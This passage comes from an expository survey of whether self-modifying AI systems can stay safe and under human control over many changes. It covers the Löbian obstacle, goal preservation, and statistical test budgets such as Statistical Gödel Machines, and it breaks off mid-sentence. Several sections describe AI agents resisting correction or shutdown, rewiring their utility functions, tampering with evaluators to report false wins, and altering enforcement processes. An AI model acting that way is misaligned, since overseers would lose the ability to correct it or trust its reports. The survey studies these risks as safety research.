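The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an assumption. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. T fails to prove φ exactly when T is consistent with "not φ", so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency and, by Gödel's result, is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

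### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a draft in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an agent that builds its own successor. The simplest version of the agent has a goal G and one rule, which is to take an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G. The agent then considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

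The agent can examine the successor's code, so it knows that the successor will take an action b only if □(b → G). It wants to conclude that b → G is true, whichever b the successor picks. For that step it needs to prove

□(b → G) → (b → G)

inside T, for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem it can do so only for those actions that it has already proved to lead to G. This is the Löbian obstacle: the agent can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T only by checking the successor's possible actions itself, in advance.

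The result is odd, since the agent acts on proofs in T all the time. In those cases, though, it has the proof and uses the conclusion directly, while with a successor it knows only that some proof will exist.

Checking every action in advance may be possible for a successor as simple as a thermostat, but not for one smarter than its builder. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares started from this problem in a 2015 paper, whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*. An agent that could predict in detail what its smarter successor will do would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, and reliable reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, is inconsistent with this principle. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real systems would base their behaviour entirely on formal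 proofs, but considered proof the best available model of reasoning about a successor in abstract terms.

The obstacle also weakens Schmidhuber's answer about later changes. To prove that a rewrite is useful when the new program will go on rewriting itself, a Gödel machine has to evaluate changes that it can't yet describe. It can use only the fact that each change will have been proved useful from its axioms. By Löb's theorem, it can't in general infer from this that the changes will be useful. The optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. However, there may be few of these apart from rewrites whose benefits don't depend on any later proof.

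### A stack of weaker theories

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. T₁ is a starting theory T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ assumes that everything T₄ proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents T₄ from proving about itself. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. The chain stops at T₀, so n theories support n agents and n − 1 modifications.

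For a billion modifications, the first agent would need a billion and one theories. A single formula with a number in it can define them all, and if T₀ proves only true statements, so does every theory above it, so a taller stack adds no risk. Branching doesn't require more theories, because two successors of the same agent can both use T₄. But the designer has to fix the limit in advance, and each successor starts from fewer assumptions than its builder, even though self-modification was meant to produce better reasoners. The stack can also be infinitely tall. An agent at the first level above all the numbered theories can choose any number for its successor, but that number then limits how many modifications can follow.

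A countdown might even be useful for human control, because a system that changes itself only when it has a proof would have to come back to people for a new theory when the stack ran out.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for chains that need not end. One method uses an infinite descending sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is a weaker property than truth, but it is enough for goals that require a checkable condition to hold at every time step. If the condition fails at some step, basic arithmetic can confirm the failure, so a consistent theory can't prove that the condition always holds.

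The trick is to make the length of the chain depend on whether standard set theory is consistent. Let theory number n contain arithmetic and the statement that if standard set theory is inconsistent, and proof number k is the first to reach a contradiction, then one can assert the consistency of arithmetic k − n times, each time for the theory with the previous assertion added. If set theory has a contradiction, the chain must end near step k. If set theory is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, there is no k and the chain has no last theory.

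With this method, each agent can approve the next, but none can prove that the approvals will continue forever, because none can rule out that a countdown is running. A cleverer sequence of theories would not help, because if arithmetic could prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, all of them would be inconsistent by Gödel's result.

Another method, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a weakened rule of self-trust:

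if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)

So when the theory proves something about κ, the agent may conclude the same about κ − 1. Each agent acts only if it has proved that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. A successor that takes over one step from now will have proved that the κ steps from that point are safe. Its builder may conclude that κ − 1 of them are safe, and it can prove directly that the handover step is safe, which brings the total back to κ. The builder therefore meets its own requirement, and the number of steps proved safe does not shrink from one agent to the next.

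The rule is true for every value of κ, by induction. At κ = 0 it has no content. If the theory is true when κ is n, then everything it proves about κ holds for n, which is all the rule means when κ is n + 1. People outside the system can use this induction to conclude that any number of steps is safe. The agents can't, because they can never prove even that κ is above zero. If they could, they could prove their own theory consistent. The method also works only for goals that an agent can meet by getting safely through one step after another.

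Without the restrictions, an agent that trusts all of its own future proofs can put off its goal forever, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows. In the paradox, an agent must make sure that somebody presses a button at some time. It reasons that it can safely wait, since its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has "proved" that somebody will.

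### Probabilities and limited computing power

The draft contained only what its abstract calls a "very crude extension" to probabilities. Logical proof is monotonic, so new information never makes a valid proof invalid. This lets a designer separate a suggester, which looks for proofs and does not have to be trusted, from a verifier, which only checks them. Probabilities, however, can change with new information. Suppose a suggester has seen 100 tests of a proposed change, 95 of which went badly, and reports only the five good results. Everything it reports is true, but the verifier still reaches the wrong conclusion. Yudkowsky noted in the comments that the separation therefore fails for agents that maximise expected utility.

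Agents with limited computing power raise a further problem, which the draft did not even partly solve. Such an agent can't find the best possible successor, and if it settles for any that is good enough, it may approve one far worse than it could have built. Yudkowsky considered Schmidhuber's rule for switching underspecified. The rule compares a rewrite with the machine's own future, so a machine with a poor searcher applies a lower standard than one with a good searcher.

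Sinick questioned whether this would matter for real systems. He thought that the first human-level AI would probably consist of many interacting specialised modules, without a mathematically defined utility function, and that MIRI's model was one of perhaps ten billion equally likely ones. Yudkowsky answered that useful ideas carry over from one design to another, and that finding out exactly what a simple model can't do is progress. Sinick's guess looks closer to today's neural networks, which have no explicit utility function. But the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on a utility function; it affects any system that approves successors because they will act on proofs in its own theory. A system that uses no proofs avoids the obstacle, but lacks the kind of guarantee Yudkowsky wanted.

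A system can use probabilities to trust its own reasoning without proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. In the long run, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against these probabilities while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the algorithm has a form of trust in its later beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% under that supposition. It also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its axioms will produce no contradiction in proofs up to any computable length. Gödel's result does not forbid this, because a high probability is not a proof.

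This would have serious gaps as a control standard. The results hold in the limit, with no useful bound on how long the algorithm takes to become reliable. A developer would need that bound, because the errors over a billion changes have to add up to very little. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its self-trust concerns later beliefs of the same algorithm, so that trust does not automatically extend to a successor with different code.

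### Changes that carry their own proofs

More recent work requires less of each proof and keeps the checker outside the part that changes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) discusses programming languages in which a running program can change the rules that execute it. Researchers built several such languages from the 1980s on and found them almost impossible to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such setting, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from their variable names, so even an obvious simplification might change a program's result.

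Amin argues that such languages are now manageable because proof checkers have become practical for large programs and language models can propose a change together with a proof. Her scheme has a substrate (the system that changes), a proposer and a gate. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search procedure. Nobody has to trust it, because the gate accepts a change only with the evidence its policy requires.

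In her main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, in which each level runs the level below. The policy requires a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the change is a conservative extension, which adds new behaviour and leaves the old behaviour unchanged. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies. Afterwards (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate blocks a change that would double every numeric result, because no proof could show that it leaves the old results unchanged.

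This kind of requirement suits long chains well because no version has to predict what its successors will do. If each version preserves everything in the one before it, then version one billion preserves everything in version 1.

The scheme avoids the Löbian obstacle because the Lean kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, stays the same throughout. People outside the system trust the kernel, and the system never has to prove that the kernel's theorems are true. The gate's policy can change, but only through another gate one level up, so a careless policy at the upper level could allow a weak one below. The kernel could certify a faster replacement by checking a proof that the replacement accepts exactly the same proofs. It could not certify that all the theorems proved this way are true, or that a stronger theory is sound, so people would still have to make those judgments.

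The example is small, and the interpreter's exact definition makes the property easy to state precisely. Amin leaves open how to describe the meaning of programs in a system that keeps changing and which pairs of substrate and gate can never work together.

### What a valid proof leaves uncertain

A proof guarantees only the properties in its specification. Schmidhuber's utility function rewards success at a task and does not require that people can still stop the machine. He also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may adopt any change that provably does not lower expected reward. If the off switch has no effect on expected reward, a rewrite that removes it passes this test, so people could lose control of the machine even though the proof is valid.

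Even if a machine proves that each rewrite raises expected utility, each can add a new risk of failure. Suppose that each of 500 rewrites raises all future reward by 1% but has a 0.1% chance of ending it permanently. Each rewrite multiplies expected reward by 1.01 × 0.999, or about 1.009, so the machine can prove that each is worthwhile. After all 500, expected reward is about 88 times its starting level, but there is a 39.4% chance that the machine has already failed. The failures are conditionally independent, even though the axioms are true. Schmidhuber's framework also permits utility functions based on the worst case, which would rule out such rewrites. Requiring a proof therefore meets Yudkowsky's condition only if the theorem limits the risk itself.

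Errors in the hardware model, by contrast, are a shared risk. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, which an idealised description of memory leaves out. Schmidhuber suggested that realistic versions should treat the hardware as error-prone, in which case theorems about the machine are true only with some probability.

Yudkowsky replies that a flaw shared by every proof does not add up along the chain. He is right that the cumulative risk has an upper limit, which is the chance that the flaw exists, but the risk does grow at first. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in the specification, the axioms or the checker, and that, if the flaw exists, each change has a 0.1% chance of triggering it. The cumulative risk is then 0.05% after 50 changes and 0.99% after 5,000. A clean record over the first 50 changes is therefore only weak evidence that there is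 no flaw, since it lowers the estimated chance of one from 1% to about 0.95%.

The limit also depends on later changes relying only on the assumptions that people examined at the start. A Gödel machine has an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem without proof, so that it can use what it observes. Each use assumes that the machine has read its memory correctly. If a system needs one new assumption per change, and each can be false independently of the others, the risk accumulates as it would without proofs.

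The standard also rejects every safe change that nobody can prove safe. This may be acceptable for an interpreter. But verifiers so far handle only narrow properties of large neural networks, so a developer who required a proof of continued human control before each change to a network's weights would have to reject nearly every update.

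## Relying on the system to preserve its own goals

A developer who can't prove that a change is safe might hope that the system will refuse changes that would alter its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its goals from modification, whatever those goals are. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. If he is right, the system enforces part of the control standard on itself, and has as much reason to do so at the billionth change as at the first.

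### Why an agent would protect its goals

A goal-directed agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best. One action it can consider is rewriting its own code, which affects everything it does afterwards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them through a mutation or a malicious suggestion. That change would be terrible by the standard of its present goal, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

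An agent deciding whether to change its goal judges the change by its present goal, because it has no other goal yet. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would probably keep making paperclips.

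Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the way the goal itself is stored, or storing the goal might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. He considered both unlikely. The third exception involves other agents. An agent that visibly adds a desire for revenge to its goals can deter attackers, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off.

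Miller and colleagues show where this exception could lead over a long chain. In their story, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off, so it changes its goals to give half the weight to their wishes. It later cuts the weight on paperclips to a third to reassure the rest of humanity. After aeons of competition with other powerful agents, it gives paperclips only a small percentage of the weight. Each change serves the goals the agent has at the time, so an agent that checks every change against its current goals can still drift far from its original one. This requires that others can at least partly observe the agent's goals and that it cares how they treat it, so an agent far more powerful than all others would have little reason to make such changes.

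### Three ways to judge a modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for some designs. At every time step in their model, an agent acts in the world and picks the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a further factor of γ < 1, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

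The agent compares its options with a value function, which adds up the discounted utility it expects from each. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their value functions:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, even if it is about to replace that policy.
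- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing normally, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the replacement, all moves would have equal utility for the agent, and it would earn only 0.1 per step as measured by its original utility function.

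| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 for every step after the replacement, however badly it will play. The ignorant agent expects to play as well as before, so it sees no difference and may accidentally ruin itself. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4.

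Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous. Once it assigns every situation the highest possible utility, its only remaining goal may be to survive and keep receiving that utility, and people could find the agent hard to stop. They warn that reinforcement learning, the standard way to train a system by reward, can create this incentive if the agent is built to optimise its utility at each moment.

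### What the theorem guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. An optimal agent won't choose a successor that would act worse in even one situation that could arise, because that situation has a probability above zero, which gives the successor a strictly lower expected value than the current policy. The next version therefore also acts optimally, and so does every version after it.

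In this model the per-step failure probability is zero, so the chain can be any length. The agent can still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as it loses nothing by the original measure.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the value function anticipates its consequences and uses the current utility function to judge the future. Their theorem establishes the "if" part. For the "only if" part, they prove that hedonistic and ignorant agents can fail, but not that every other design can.

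The guarantee also has limits that matter for real systems. The agent has to know which of its actions will modify it and how, and nobody knows this for most updates to a neural network. The theorem assumes that the environment does not react to the modifications, which excludes the bargaining in Miller and colleagues' story. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess agent would not replace its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

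### When the agent is only nearly perfect

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent always takes the best possible action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption and keeps the rest of the model. It considers agents that sometimes choose a worse action than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly wrong model of their environment, or discount the future too steeply. The damage can grow along the chain only in the first case.

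To model such an agent, they assume that the expected value of its initial choice falls short of the best possible by at most ε. That choice includes the policy it hands over to. They then ask how much of the value still attainable at step t the later versions might lose, and prove this bound on the expected loss:

loss at step t ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The reason is that the agent discounts future losses, so at the start it counts a loss of δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. Its error at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. This bound grows exponentially with t until it reaches the largest possible loss.

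To prove that this can happen, Tětek and colleagues construct an agent with two actions, worth 1 and 0. Each version hands over to the next, and the early versions always take the good action, while all versions after a certain point take the bad one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the maximum total value is 100, so the agent starts out within one ten-thousandth of perfect. The bound on the loss is about 1.5 at step 501 and reaches 100 at step 918, so from that step on the agent may earn nothing. The first version accepts this because discounting makes everything after step 917 worth less than 0.01 to it.

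Someone watching the agent's rewards would see flawless performance for 917 steps. The decline is in what each version will pass on to later versions. By version 800, the agent has lost about 30% of the value still attainable, although it has not yet taken a bad action.

A smaller error helps very little. If ε is a billion times smaller, at 10⁻¹¹, the agent can still lose everything from step 2,980 onwards. To keep the loss below 1% after a billion steps with the same discount factor, ε would need more than four million zeros after the decimal point. Discounting less helps far more. If the agent discounted by only one part in a billion per step, the bound would grow by a factor of just 2.7 over a billion steps. But the agent would have to plan almost perfectly over that period, and Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may introduce discounting because long-term planning takes too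 much computation.

The proof of goal preservation therefore holds for a perfect optimiser but not for a nearly perfect one. When ε is zero, the bound on the loss is zero at every step, but for any positive ε, the guarantee eventually disappears.

This is a worst-case result, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would behave this badly. The construction places errors where they do the most harm, and random errors might do much less. The loss is also small by the first version's own standards, since it never exceeds ε at the start, but it falls on the people who depend on the system at step 918.

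### Checking every version

The bound applies the limit of ε only to the first version, so one remedy is to apply it to every version. Version 800 in the example would then fail, because its choice of successor loses about 30 and the limit is 0.01. Someone would have to detect this before any bad action occurred, and the system could not be relied on to do so, because its own judgment allowed the decline.

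Even then, a limit on expected loss can allow rare disasters, just as a proof of higher expected utility can. With γ = 0.99, if every step has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all future value, the expected value falls by just under 0.01, so every version passes.

A more encouraging result in the paper is that replacing a later version with the first one loses at most ε, as long as the first version is still within ε of optimal in the situation at hand, and it may recover a great deal. This is a reason to keep the original and the ability to return to it. But this remedy looks better in the model than it would in practice, because the model's first version is already almost perfect. In a real chain of self-improvement, going back would also mean giving up whatever the system had gained.

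### Errors that don't grow can still be large

An agent is more stable if its knowledge is slightly wrong but it always chooses the best action according to that knowledge. Tětek and colleagues show that self-modification does not increase the most such an agent can lose, because it never picks a successor that it judges to be worse. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 out of 100, however long the chain.

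Other errors in the agent's knowledge can cause large losses from the start. In one of their constructions, a risky action has a small chance at each step of ending all reward forever, and a safe action has none. If that chance is 2% but the agent believes both actions carry a 1% chance, it may keep choosing the risky one. It would then lose about two thirds of the attainable value, even though its estimate for each action is off by only one percentage point.

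Steep discounting can lose even more value. Suppose people want the agent to discount by 0.1% per step, but it discounts by 1%. To this agent, the first 69 steps are worth slightly more than all later steps together, so it would choose full reward for 69 steps and nothing afterwards over nothing for 69 steps and full reward afterwards. At the 0.1% rate, this choice wastes about 87% of the maximum value.

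An agent may also know its goal exactly but be unable to compute how well a change serves it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a system that accepts an update only if the update lets it solve more tasks within a time limit. The paper proves that over a series of updates, the number of tasks solved within the limit can rise from 0 to k while the number solvable with unlimited time falls from 2k to k. For example, a system might start out able to solve 200 tasks, but none within the limit. If each update speeds up one task and breaks another, after 100 updates the system solves 100 tasks within the limit and can no longer solve the other 100. Every update passes the check without any deception. A re-evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

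Today's language-model agents have no explicit utility function to protect, and experiments with written values test the argument only indirectly. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) let coding agents edit their stated values at each iteration, and the agents made the statements longer and more specific to the task. Average final scores varied three times as widely between value sets when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. So the agents did not treat the written values as something to preserve. But written values may be closer to instructions than to goals, and an agent that mainly pursues a high score would have good reason to rewrite instructions that hinder it.

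### Stability is not yet human control

An agent that perfectly preserves its goal will preserve it even if it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specify the initial utility function incorrectly and later want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. Their theorem covers only changes an agent makes to itself, but the same reasoning applies to changes made by others. Suppose the chess agent expects a total reward of 5. Its designers want to make it a gentler opponent for beginners, which would reduce the total to 3 by its current utility function. The agent would give up any amount of reward below 2 to stop them. Omohundro expected even a chess robot to resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off.

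This makes the base case more important. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the initial goal is dangerously wrong, and overseers could later find and correct nine out of ten such errors. The remaining risk would be 0.5%. If the agent can block corrections, the risk stays at 5%, even if its goal never drifts. A nearly perfect optimiser could resist corrections from people and still drift from the original goal through its own modifications.

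A system can resist correction without openly opposing it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want. That future learning is a threat by the standard of its current utility function, so a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a related concern about changes that improve performance but reduce the system's capacity to generalise from new data. Overseers could still send corrections to such a system, but the corrections would have little effect. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent also has an incentive to modify the enforcement process if human enforcement stands between it and its goal.

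Goal preservation supports human control only if the goal includes accepting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) attempts this by converting an ordinary goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates.

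## Statistical tests with a lifetime error budget

A developer who can't prove that a change is safe, and can't rely on the system to refuse bad changes, can still test each change. Every test has some chance of giving the wrong answer, so a standard based on tests has to limit the total chance of error over the whole chain. Tests can meet a very strict limit when they check whether a change improves average performance, but they are much worse at ruling out rare disasters.

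### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, each with the same chance p of failure, and none fails. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. A single failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

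For a chain of 500 changes with a total risk of 1%, the risk limit is 1 in 50,000 per change, and showing that a change meets it requires 150,000 clean trials. For a billion changes, the limit is 10⁻¹¹, which requires 3 × 10¹¹ clean trials, as many as the changes in 300 complete chains. At a thousand trials per second, this would take more than nine years. Each trial would also have to be a realistic self-modification that could reveal a loss of control without causing one.

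A clean record also predicts less than one might expect. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after n clean changes the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

A system that has made 500 changes without a failure therefore has only about an even chance of making the next 500 without one. To have a 99% chance of making a billion changes without a failure, it would first need about 99 billion without one. A developer may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate from the outset, but then the confidence comes mostly from those reasons, and the record adds very little.

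### The precedent in aviation

Aviation engineers have already faced this problem. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, and those systems increasingly depend on software. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked through an example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with ten thousand copies.

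Software failure rates can fall as bugs are fixed, much as the risk per change might fall as a self-modifying system improves, but testing cannot confirm that the trend continues far enough to meet the aviation requirement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. The fitted trend cuts the failure rate about fourfold with each bug removed, so 23 removals would meet the requirement. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

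Redundancy has a similar problem. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. If the errors aren't independent, Butler and Finelli's rough upper bound is about 1% per hour. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Such an experiment isn't possible for more reliable programs, because shared errors can be too rare to observe but still common enough to matter. If one shared error occurred every ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

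Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took a similar view of software that needs ultra-high dependability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports. The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although its own guidance says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

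Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both. One was to relax the requirement to a level that tests can verify, and the other was to give up on establishing it by experiment. For self-modification, relaxing the requirement means accepting a short chain or a higher total risk. The problem is also harder than in aviation, where the program that flies is the one engineers tested, because a self-modifying system becomes a different system with every accepted change.

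### Why confidence is cheap

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. One is the chance that a test gives the wrong answer, and the other is the failure rate of the thing under test. The chance of a wrong answer is cheap to reduce. By Hoeffding's inequality, if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent samples exceeds the true mean by ε or more with a probability of at most

e^(−2nε²)

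To keep the error probability below x, a developer needs n = ln(1/x)/(2ε²) samples. With ε = 0.01, that is about 23,000 samples for x = 1% and about 95,000 for x = 6 × 10⁻⁹.

| x | Samples to bound a mean within 0.01, with error probability x | Clean trials to show a failure rate below x, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 23,000 | 300 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 95,000 | 500 million |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 127,000 | 300 billion |

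The middle column grows with the logarithm of 1/x, while the right-hand column grows with 1/x itself. This is why Yudkowsky's 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is feasible as an error probability but not as a failure rate.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use cheap confidence to replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's machine requires. Their system has to show, with fresh data, that a new version scores higher on average than the current one. Before the first test, the developer chooses δ, the total chance over the system's lifetime of accepting even one change that is not an improvement. Each change then goes through these steps:

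1. A proposer, which can be a person or any search algorithm, suggests changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the score and the test.
3. It opens confirmation attempt number k and reserves a share αₖ of the error budget before seeing any confirmation data.
4. It scores both versions on the same fresh examples and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at error level αₖ.
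5. It records the result and the spent share, then makes its next proposals from whichever version is now in place.

Changes that fail the test also use up their share of the error budget. If they didn't, a system could keep testing useless changes at a 5% error level, and it would have a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one of the first hundred.

One version of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on each example. Each bet multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score on that example minus the current version's. The system can check the stake after every example, and it accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/αₖ. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/αₖ is at most αₖ.

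For example, suppose λ = 0.2 and every example is a clear win (X = 1). At an error level of 2.5%, the stake has to reach 40, which takes 21 wins. At an error level of 1 in 2,200, it takes 43 wins.

The shares must add up to no more than δ. One possible schedule is

αₖ = 6δ/(π²k²)

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. If δ is 1%, the first test gets about 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the thousandth 6 × 10⁻⁹, the figure in the middle row of the table. The billionth gets 6 × 10⁻²¹. With Hoeffding's inequality and ε = 0.01, that test would need about 233,000 samples, only ten times as many as a single test at 1%. Wu and colleagues also use αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)], which adds up to δ because each term equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1).

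Their main theorem holds because the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances at each attempt, which is at most δ. The attempts don't have to be independent, but given everything that has happened before attempt k, the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version must be at most αₖ. If the same score is used throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls from one version to the next, however long the chain.

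### How the budget performed

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a numerical integration routine, where each change altered how finely the routine divides an interval. They knew the true score of every setting, so they could count errors exactly over 2,000 chains of 40 proposals. When the system adopted any change that looked better on eight examples, 76.5% of chains accepted at least one harmful change. With the error budget, none did, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. The error budget also raised the final share of problems solved from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required about nine times as many comparisons.

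This supports a lifetime budget less than it appears to, because testing every change at a fixed 5% level also produced no errors and needed fewer comparisons. When Wu and colleagues required greater accuracy from the routine, screening on eight examples did as well as the full method.

The budget reduced errors in a simulation with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes. With the budget, 0.15–0.20% of chains accepted at least one useless or harmful change, compared with 3.35–3.95% when every test used the 5% level. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of useless changes rather than harmful ones. The budget also lowered final scores in all four settings. When even the larger improvements were small, the average chain accepted 0.3 helpful changes with the budget and 1.3 without it.

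The strict levels of later tests explain part of this loss. With at most 512 observations, the test detected an improvement of 0.10 in 28.7% of cases at the 5% level but in 4.6% at the level of the tenth attempt. No test with that stricter level and the same maximum number of observations could have detected the improvement in more than 14.6% of cases.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where its parent was right. The system adopted it, and accuracy on separate held-out images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. A second candidate, trained from the adopted version, looked slightly better in development but did better than its parent on 401 test draws and worse on 405, so the system rejected it. These two attempts used two thirds of a 5% error budget. They show that the procedure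 can run on a real neural network, but provide almost no evidence about a long chain. Wu and colleagues do not count gains from earlier experiments with another image classifier and a simulated moon lander as certified, because the recorded bounds do not support them.

### What the error budget does not cover

Under the theorem, accepting a change that raises the average score but occasionally causes a loss of control is not an error. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses. The δ in this method is therefore different from the cumulative risk of losing control, even when both are 1%. A developer could test for loss of control directly, but would need the hundreds of billions of clean trials that the 3/n rule requires for a billion changes.

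A developer might instead require that each change lower a safety score only slightly, if at all. Small losses can then add up, unless the developer also compares new versions with an approved earlier one. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in updates to medical prediction models and called it "bio-creep".

The guarantee also depends on parts of the system that must not change: the evaluator, the access to test data, the test itself and the record of spent budget. Wu and colleagues call these parts a protected verification layer. If the system improves its evaluator, the old certificates do not authorise the change, and the developer needs a separate argument for the new evaluator. The same is true when the system's tasks change. Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the method but, according to Wu and colleagues, leaves open whether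 it remains safe when the system's own changes shift the distribution.

A test of a new training procedure has to compare many fresh training runs, because evidence about one trained network does not certify the procedure that produced it. Even then, the test covers only the average result. This limit matters for changes to what Pu and colleagues call the update function, since one bad run could produce the version that makes all later changes.

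### When acceptances stop

Because later tests get ever smaller shares of the budget, one might expect a system to stop improving eventually. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens under specific conditions. Their Proposition 1 assumes the following:

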